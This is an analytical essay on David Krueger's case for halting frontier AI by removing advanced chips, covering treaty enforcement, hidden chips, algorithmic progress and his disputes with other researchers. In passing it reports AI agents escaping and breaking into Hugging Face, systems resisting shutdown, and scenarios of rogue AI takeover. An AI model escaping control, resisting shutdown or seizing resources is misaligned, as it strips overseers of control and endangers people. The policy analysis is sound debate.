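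If the list of permitted computations can grow, the two governments also need a shared safety standard. Krueger doubts that any tests could provide one, and expects each government to favour tests that suit its own systems. They could require every system to pass both sides' tests, but he thinks it may be easier to fool a test than to write one that nobody can fool. Removing the chips avoids that dispute but leaves a simpler one about which chips count as advanced, such as whether to include the graphics cards in gaming computers.

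The treaties also differ in how much time other countries would have to respond to a violation. If the chips remain, a government can renounce the agreement and use them however it likes. Training a more powerful model might take months, but adapting an existing one could take days, and Krueger thinks unauthorised use of a model might leave only seconds to respond. Rivals might feel they had to attack immediately. If the chips and fabs are gone, the violator has to rebuild an industry that relies on knowledge no single TSMC employee has. Other countries would then probably have years to negotiate.

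This is Krueger's best argument, because the extra time helps even if inspectors are no better at preventing violations. It also explains why he would remove chips instead of switching them off. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a last resort in which states disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, but a government could reconnect them quickly. The years of warning still depend on finding nearly all the chips, because a country that had secretly kept enough of them could begin training at once.

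Krueger concludes that anyone who thinks a halt is too hard to enforce should expect other international agreements to be even harder to enforce. A reader objected that regulation might be harder to enforce and still be the better choice if its other advantages were large enough. Krueger had already clarified his comparison by imagining a magic wand that gets a policy adopted but does not control what people do afterwards, but this doesn't answer the objection. Without the wand, modest rules that many countries adopt could reduce the risk more than a strict treaty that nobody signs.

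### Manheim's reply and the case for safety cases

David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, largely agreed with Krueger but thought he had started an unnecessary fight. In his reply, he argued that treaties, regulation and research can complement each other because they deal with different problems. Countries can handle fraud, discrimination and liability through their own laws, and an international treaty would be a clumsy way to do it. But no country can end an international race by regulating itself. Researchers can develop measurements and tools, regulators can make companies use them, and treaties can give governments a reason to hold back together.

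Krueger answered that he had not meant to present stopping and regulation as opposing choices. He thinks a halt is probably a precondition for any regulation that would slow AI significantly, since countries could then regulate without worrying as much about falling behind. He also edited his post, which had originally included the view that governments cannot regulate AI internationally "in any substantive way". The revised version mentions only regulation that would appreciably slow development or deployment in key areas. This narrower claim is easier to defend, and little disagreement with Manheim remains.

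A commenter on *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* disagreed more substantially and defended mandatory safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The commenter noted that Krueger had co-written an influential paper on safety cases. The commenter agreed that a few tests cannot prove much, but saw this as a reason to demand better evidence and have independent experts review it. The commenter argued that companies would then invest more in safety, and regulators could block any system without an adequate case. A government could start with the largest companies, perhaps in California, and seek international agreement later. The commenter also feared that under a pause, rogue or secret projects would replace companies that regulators can see.

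Krueger has not answered the commenter directly, but his post contains part of an answer. He writes that testing makes sense only if developers have to stop when their systems fail. If nobody can currently show that a superintelligent system is safe, a strict requirement to do so would amount to a halt. An important advantage of safety cases is that developers could resume work when they had good evidence, without waiting for governments to renegotiate a treaty. But the commenter's plan doesn't solve the enforcement problem between rivals. China would still need to know that American regulators were applying the standard, and that no secret American project was avoiding it.

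### Whether a frightened public would want a halt

Krueger makes the political case in a separate post. He argues that if public opinion shifts as fast as he expects, removing the chips will soon look moderate. He thinks people will prefer a halt partly because they have other worries about AI besides losing control of it. Most people will not be reassured that companies can control their systems if AI takes everyone's jobs. Many would also dislike a world in which humans are obsolete.

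He also expects frightened people to distrust complicated plans. "Stop AI" is easy to understand, while a licensing system depends on details that only specialists can judge and gives some authority control over a very powerful technology. This is a reasonable guess about public opinion, though people who distrust their government may not want it to close a whole industry either. One reader made roughly that objection, and others doubted that public disapproval could outweigh the profits and military advantages of AI. Another replied that public concern only has to persuade politicians that they can safely act on fears they already have.

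*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an early October AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent too slowly. After the US midterms, Krueger noted in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026) that 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. He also cited polling in which most Americans supported US companies pausing on their own until Congress acts.

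These results show that slowing AI is popular, and support for a unilateral pause is stronger than one might have expected. They are weaker evidence of support for dismantling the industry. A voter can oppose a data centre because of electricity bills, or think AI is moving too fast, without wanting to give up the AI tools they use at work. Krueger's prediction is about a public much more frightened than today's, so current polls can't confirm or refute it.

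### Cost and the power to enforce

Critics of the April post objected that medicine, finance and science depend on computing, and that closing a multi-trillion-dollar industry would be disastrous. Krueger had argued that consumers would lose little except AI, because phones and laptops have not improved much recently. That underestimates the cost, because investors, workers and businesses that rely on AI would also lose. Compensating companies would move much of the cost to taxpayers.

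By November Krueger had a better answer, a paper he had written with a team of 26 researchers. It proposes a "hardwired" pause, in which companies would stop making chips that can train AI and instead build "inference-only" chips, which would run only finished models that had been approved. People could keep using existing AI, which would remove a large part of the economic objection. Krueger says these chips could not advance frontier AI even if someone stole them or smuggled them abroad.

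The newer plan gives up some of the April plan's advantages, including some of its response time. Companies would need working fabs to make the inference-only chips, so a government that broke the agreement would not have to rebuild the industry. It could switch a fab back to an older design, and other countries might have months to respond instead of years. The plan also allows existing models to keep running, and Krueger warned in April that people could use them to make progress without training. He may still be right that the compromise is worthwhile.

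Enforcement also creates a danger. A computing specialist who has advised the US government on chip export controls argues that whoever controls the world's AI chips would hold enormous power and could use it to establish a permanent authoritarian state. He looked for a technical way to block only dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

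Krueger's April plan partly avoids this problem, because once the chips are gone, nobody can abuse control over them. He says governments would have to watch some former industry workers but would not need anything close to mass surveillance. Inspectors would still need powers to search for hidden chips, and he does not explain who would limit those powers. The hardwired pause is more vulnerable to the objection, since whoever decides which models to approve would have considerable power. Krueger expects the public to reject plans that give authorities power over AI.

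### Secret chips and better algorithms

A government might agree to a halt and continue in secret. Krueger answers that it would have to hide many existing chips or make new ones. His team's analysis suggests that more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips could be located and governed, though the remainder is more worrying than its small share suggests. Making new chips in secret looks very hard for now, as *How to Catch a GPU* also found.

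Suppose the world has chips equivalent to 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia model, and 0.1 per cent of them, or 20,000, go missing. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 145 days. The 20 million figure is invented for illustration, and one government would have to collect all the missing chips in one place and power them without anyone noticing. But a run of that size is not small by the standards of frontier AI.

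In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed the most to recent growth in capabilities. The LessWrong user backslashN called this really bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Another user replied that Kaplan had written "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may have needed more compute.

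Estimates of how quickly the compute requirement falls vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16 to 60 times a year for the fall in compute needed to match an existing level of capability. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would need a hundredfold reduction to fit under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. If these rates hold, that will take about 2.6 years at sixfold, 1.7 at sixteenfold and 1.1 at sixtyfold.

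Algorithmic progress would probably be slower under a halt, because researchers need compute to find and test better algorithms. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Krueger's plan has an advantage over MIRI's because it would remove most of the hardware that researchers use for experiments. But his April posts discuss only the spread of chips, chipmaking technology and stronger models, not better algorithms. Even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, after two years 20,000 hidden chips could do as much as 180,000 chips running today's algorithms, so governments would have to keep finding more of the missing chips to maintain the same protection.

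## Disputes with sceptics and differences from other academics

Krueger has been arguing with other AI researchers about extinction since he was a master's student in Montreal, where one of his first opponents was his supervisor. Much of the record comes from blog posts he wrote in spring 2026, after many researchers had moved towards his view. His opponents' accounts, where they exist, are worth comparing with his.

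### The email thread in Bengio's group

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, arguing that AI could become far more intelligent than people and would then probably wipe them out. Yoshua Bengio, then Krueger's supervisor, played down such fears on Radio-Canada. According to Krueger, Bengio then posted the interview to the research group's mailing list, along with an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's first big open letter. The letter came out in January 2015, so the exchange took place around then.

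Krueger replied that he agreed "more with the alarmists (although certainly not entirely)". He thought the research agenda published with the letter lacked urgency, and he quoted its warning that a system trying to complete a task has a reason to avoid being switched off. He wanted researchers to refocus radically on the dangers. But he thought political change was an even bigger priority, because the immediate rewards of powerful AI would outweigh the long-term risks for many competing companies and countries. Krueger wrote 21 of the thread's 66 replies, and Bengio wrote 11.

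Krueger has published his own opening email but not Bengio's replies, so Bengio's objections come from Krueger's memory. He recalls Bengio saying that people "read too much science fiction", and arguing in person that whales have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent. Krueger cites the whale argument as an example of how poor the counterarguments were. It was reasonable about brains, since size alone doesn't produce intelligence, but it turned out to be misleading about neural networks. Bengio later wrote that GPT-4 had made clear progress in reasoning, probably through more compute, longer training and more or better data rather than a fundamental change in design.

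That remark comes from Bengio's *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), which explains why he had discounted the danger for so long. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, and the systems in his lab were too incompetent to seem threatening. He also thought it was hard to design safety mechanisms for machines that nobody yet knew how to build. He was glad some people studied AI safety, but he carried on with his own research. He thanks Krueger in the acknowledgements and does not mention the thread.

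The two accounts fit together fairly well. In *Diary of a Doomer*, the second part of his recollections, Krueger says Bengio soon stopped treating the concern as nonsense and began calling it valid but not pressing. Bengio says a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell made him more aware of the risk, but he changed his mind only after ChatGPT and GPT-4 persuaded him that human-level AI was probably 5 to 20 years away. So Krueger was right earlier, though Bengio credits the technology with convincing him, not the arguments on the mailing list.

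Bengio has since criticised himself more harshly. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter of 8 October, he wrote that he had "minimized the arguments of some of my colleagues" and had fallen into motivated reasoning, believing what let him continue the work he loved. His admission supports Krueger's claim in New Scientist that researchers dismissed the risk for cultural reasons, at least in one important case. Krueger was more generous to the doubters in 2019, when he was still a doctoral student. He conceded in the title of his post *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* that people can dismiss the risk by following rules of thumb that usually work.

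Krueger names Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun among the other leading researchers who played down the danger in the mid-2010s. He also recalls Andrew Ng, another prominent machine learning researcher, comparing concern about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The serious objection behind the joke is that research on a distant problem may be wasted. Krueger answers that reducing the risk might take major breakthroughs and a coordinated international response, neither of which can be achieved quickly. Hinton and Bengio have both since come to take the risk seriously. LeCun had not signed the 2023 extinction statement when The New York Times reported its release.

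### The limits of current methods

LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have long argued that the methods behind today's AI are fundamentally limited. LeCun thinks that language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, lack the understanding of the physical world that people use to plan. Marcus thinks neural networks are unreliable in situations unlike their training data and need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning. People who doubt current methods can still worry about AI, as Marcus did when he signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause.

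One of LeCun's arguments is that a language model's errors accumulate because it produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For a 5,000-token answer with an error rate of one in 1,000, that chance is less than 1 per cent. But the calculation assumes that the model cannot correct its mistakes. If it corrects 99 per cent of them, the effective error rate falls to one in 100,000 and the chance of a correct answer rises to about 95 per cent.

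AI's abilities in late 2026 count heavily against the pessimistic version. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and a computer checked the proof. Systems that inevitably lost their way in long chains of reasoning could not have found it. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had produced the solution in 88 hours.

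Marcus can fairly point out that proof checkers are symbolic programs, and that mathematics is unusually easy to check. Progress on messier work has also been fast, but it started from a low level. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The agent still fell short on most projects, but a sixteenfold improvement in about a year is hard to reconcile with a fundamental limit.

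Krueger complains that sceptics offer "empty reassurances based on limitations of current technology". His argument does not require language models to become superintelligent, because someone could invent a better method, as LeCun himself is trying to do. If language models lack something needed for superintelligence, that would affect Krueger's timeline, and therefore his case against waiting, more than the underlying danger.

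### Whether a capable system would turn on people

Some of Krueger's disputes are with people who expect powerful AI soon. On 12 November 2022 Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that AI with general human abilities was probably less than two decades away and that extinction risk was real. But he thought people overestimated the chance that such a system would decide to kill everyone as a means to some other goal. Krueger (2022), then at Cambridge, replied the next day that the thread contained good points that many in the field underappreciated, though he had "several significant disagreements". LeCun goes further than Achiam and argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate.

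Krueger's view is closer to Achiam's than one might expect. He says he was never quite convinced that superintelligent systems would necessarily want to take over. In interviews with Mattila in April and June 2026, he said the source of the problem was more likely social than technical. Companies might deliberately build systems that ruthlessly pursue profit because those systems beat the competition, or they might build dangerous systems through carelessness.

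This makes his argument harder to dismiss, since companies' behaviour under competition is much easier to observe than the motives of future machines. But he also has to show that a ruthless system would become too powerful for laws, customers and rival systems to restrain, and that its goals would be incompatible with human survival. Krueger told Mattila that rogue systems might kill people directly, or might build so much computing infrastructure that the heat made the Earth uninhabitable. He admits that he does not know which path to extinction is most likely.

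### Present harms and company hype

Many critics objected to the priorities of the 2023 extinction statement. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction* reported complaints that the statement drew attention to a hypothetical danger and away from problems some of its signatories had created. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* listed algorithmic harm, exploited workers, stolen data and the climate effects of AI's energy use.

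*Disagreements over the prioritization of existential risk from AI* (2023) describes a July article in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and three researchers affiliated with the Mila institute, Blake Richards, Dhanya Sridhar and Guillaume Lajoie, argued against making the risk of extinction the priority. Krueger joined Mila the following year.

The objection is most persuasive when it concerns attention and influence, and this part of it can be right even if extinction is possible. Politicians have limited time, and a company that describes its product as powerful enough to end the world is also advertising it. The company may then help write rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

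Krueger replies that AI safety existed before Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, so the concern cannot be a corporate scam. That shows the companies did not invent the fear, but they can still profit from it. A better reply is that Krueger wants governments to close down most of these companies' business, which would make little sense as marketing. Bengio told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that he understood why people suspected a stunt, but that many independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour of recent AI agents.

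Krueger also thinks the critics are wrong to treat the two concerns as competing for attention. Before he learned about deep learning, he worried that cheap, stupid algorithms would decide who got jobs and what people could buy, and he sympathizes with people who think this is happening now. Gradual disempowerment includes many of the same complaints about work and corporate power. But a ban on stronger models would not help someone whom an existing system has unfairly rejected for a job.

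### How quickly institutions would give way

In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept much more about AI's abilities than LeCun or Marcus do. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on capabilities. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

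Mattila, who describes himself as a sceptic of doomsday scenarios, had put a simpler version of this objection to Krueger. He asked how AI could take charge of a small African village that lacked basic infrastructure, and said humans were very good at obstructing technology, even against their own interests. Many poor countries have also kept their sovereignty despite being far weaker than others.

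Krueger answered that human labour is the bottleneck in producing machines, and that AI will remove it. He expected superhuman AI within about four years and superhuman robots perhaps four years after that. Robots could then mine materials, build factories and design more robots without human help. People who refused to use AI would lose power to those who used it, and the most aggressive adopters would hand their decisions to it. He also disputed that weak countries are fully sovereign now. Mattila remained doubtful about a takeover, but said he found the scenario more convincing because he already saw people, himself included, leaving personal choices to ChatGPT.

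The institutional objection is strongest against gradual disempowerment, which depends on companies and governments handing work and decisions to AI. Slow organisations would give people more time to notice and resist. The objection is weaker against rogue AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need hospitals or ministries to adopt them, and AI research can speed up even if only a few laboratories automate it. But to exploit any advantage in the physical world, a rogue system would still need energy, equipment and probably human help, so institutions remain relevant.

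Mattila also objected that the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to restrict basic freedoms, who must first show that an apocalypse is plausible. He regards AI as code and information, unlike a nuclear weapon. Krueger puts the burden on the companies, as he did in the dispute over OpenAI's escaped agents. Both rules exist in ordinary law, where governments must justify restrictions on speech and drug companies must show that their products are safe. The drug comparison fits frontier AI better if a single failure could kill people who never agreed to the risk, but it does not settle how far governments may go to prevent such a failure.

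Critics of pausing also doubt that campaigning for it helps. In *Against Doom and Pause AI*, the blogger segyges argues that AI is roughly a normal science with substantial risks, and that campaigning for a ban makes better measures, such as safety evaluations, harder to introduce. The blogger also says AI has no real equivalent of uranium for governments to control. Krueger partly answers this with his treaty, which is built on treating advanced chips as that equivalent. He has also replied to Anton Leicht, a policy writer who opposes trying to pause AI. In *My last 7 blog posts*, he called Leicht's reasoning "sloppy".

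### How unusual his estimate is

Krueger's estimate that extinction is "more likely than not" is far above the typical answer in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Their median estimate of the probability that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5 per cent, and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

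Krueger's figure is therefore more than ten times the median. The mean also limits how many respondents can agree with him. Fewer than a third can have answered 50 per cent or more, because a third answering that high would have raised the mean to at least 16.7 per cent even if everyone else had answered zero. The true share is probably much smaller.

The comparison is imperfect because the researchers answered in late 2023, before most of the progress described above, and only about 15 per cent of those invited took part. The question also set no deadline and counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, which should make high answers more common. Krueger's estimate also assumes that governments do not change course, while respondents could allow for a change.

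Krueger has argued that a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years would justify removing advanced chips, so people can support his policy without sharing his much higher estimate of the risk. In a survey of researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. The survey does not show that these researchers expected the danger so soon or supported his remedy, but it shows that taking the danger seriously was not a fringe position.

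Krueger is less of an outlier among AI safety specialists. Irving gives a similar estimate, and Paul Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano has become much more pessimistic since 2020, when Alignment Newsletter's *Why AI risk might be solved* summarised the relative optimism of four researchers, including him.

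### Other plans for slowing down

On 14 September 2026 Krueger, who was then running Evitable, told Vennavally-Rao that the world needed "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development". Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published a call for a slowdown two days earlier.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out more of Amodei's plan in November. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block dangerous training. Companies might also wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If, purely for illustration, five such steps separated current models from superintelligence, the waits would add 10 to 15 months. Governments could cause much longer delays by blocking training, but Amodei opposes a general pause. Krueger had already called the September proposals inadequate.

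The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes a much longer delay. In its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group thinks people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it. Kokotajlo told Semafor that they were "not exactly de-growthers" and wanted the benefits of AI without the risks.

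The plan, like Krueger's, relies on a verified agreement between the two governments, but it would use the time differently. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would still grow extremely fast, and only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. The group wants to spread power widely during the transition. From Krueger's point of view, though, people would lose the economic importance that protects them while researchers tried to solve alignment, so a plan that prevented rogue AI could still produce gradual disempowerment.

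Bengio is closer to Krueger on urgency. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, on 23 September 2026, he asked for licences, compulsory liability insurance and international agreements, and said developers must demonstrate to independent experts that a system is safe to train and deploy. In his October letter he wrote that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". If applied strictly, Bengio's requirement, like mandatory safety cases, could halt development until developers had good enough evidence of safety, whereas Krueger would remove the hardware.

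Bengio is also more guarded than Krueger about the outcome. He told AFP in an interview that "one extreme could be the destruction of humanity" (*'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Krueger presents extinction as the probable result of the present course.

Christiano stated his position on a halt more clearly in 2023 than in his recent warning. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he wrote that a long-lasting, well-enforced global pause, including a moratorium on making some kinds of computing hardware, would significantly reduce the risk if the world were united behind it. He thought governments were unlikely to adopt one without much clearer evidence of danger. The pause he described is very close in substance to Krueger's later plan. Their main difference then was about political feasibility, which Krueger thinks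 a campaign can change.

Many professors share parts of Krueger's position. Hinton, Bengio and others signed the statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, and Bengio agrees that nobody yet knows how to make a powerful agent controllable. David Duvenaud, a professor at the University of Toronto, co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment. In an interview with Wilbin, he compared humanity to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats had land and political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Krueger's chip proposal also has some academic support, since he wrote the hardwired-pause paper with a large team. He differs from Bengio and Hinton in combining a very high estimate of the risk with a call for an indefinite halt and a plan to dismantle much of the industry.

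### A technical researcher's doubts about technical research

Krueger ran a technical safety lab at Cambridge even while writing that technical research was unlikely to be decisive. The Montreal email shows that he had given priority to political change years before he had a lab. Research can still be useful when it isn't sufficient, and his group's work on goal misgeneralization gave people a concrete reason to worry about alignment. His political argument would be weaker without evidence of that kind.

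Krueger's later criticism goes further. He told Mattila he had left the UK's AI Safety Institute mainly because he could not continue his public outreach there and because its technical research and testing seemed inadequate. He said testing "provides false assurances". If so, some safety research does harm by making companies look more careful than they are, and more of it would not necessarily help. Bengio similarly thinks companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough, but he still believes in technical research outside them. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit developing AI meant to be safe by design, and wrote in October that he had never been more confident of a path to AI that stays under human control.

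Krueger sees no such path yet. He told Mattila that the problems of alignment, testing and interpretability (understanding how a system reaches its decisions) might take decades to solve, or be effectively unsolvable for current kinds of systems. This is the judgement of someone who has worked in the field, but Bengio, who has at least as much experience, disagrees.

Krueger's proposal gives technical research a larger role than his criticism suggests. He told Mattila that governments should get rid of advanced AI and then use the time to work out the technical and social questions "to our satisfaction". Research may not stop the race, but under that plan the halt could end safely only if researchers eventually succeeded. They would have to do much of the work without the advanced chips and frontier models that alignment researchers now use.
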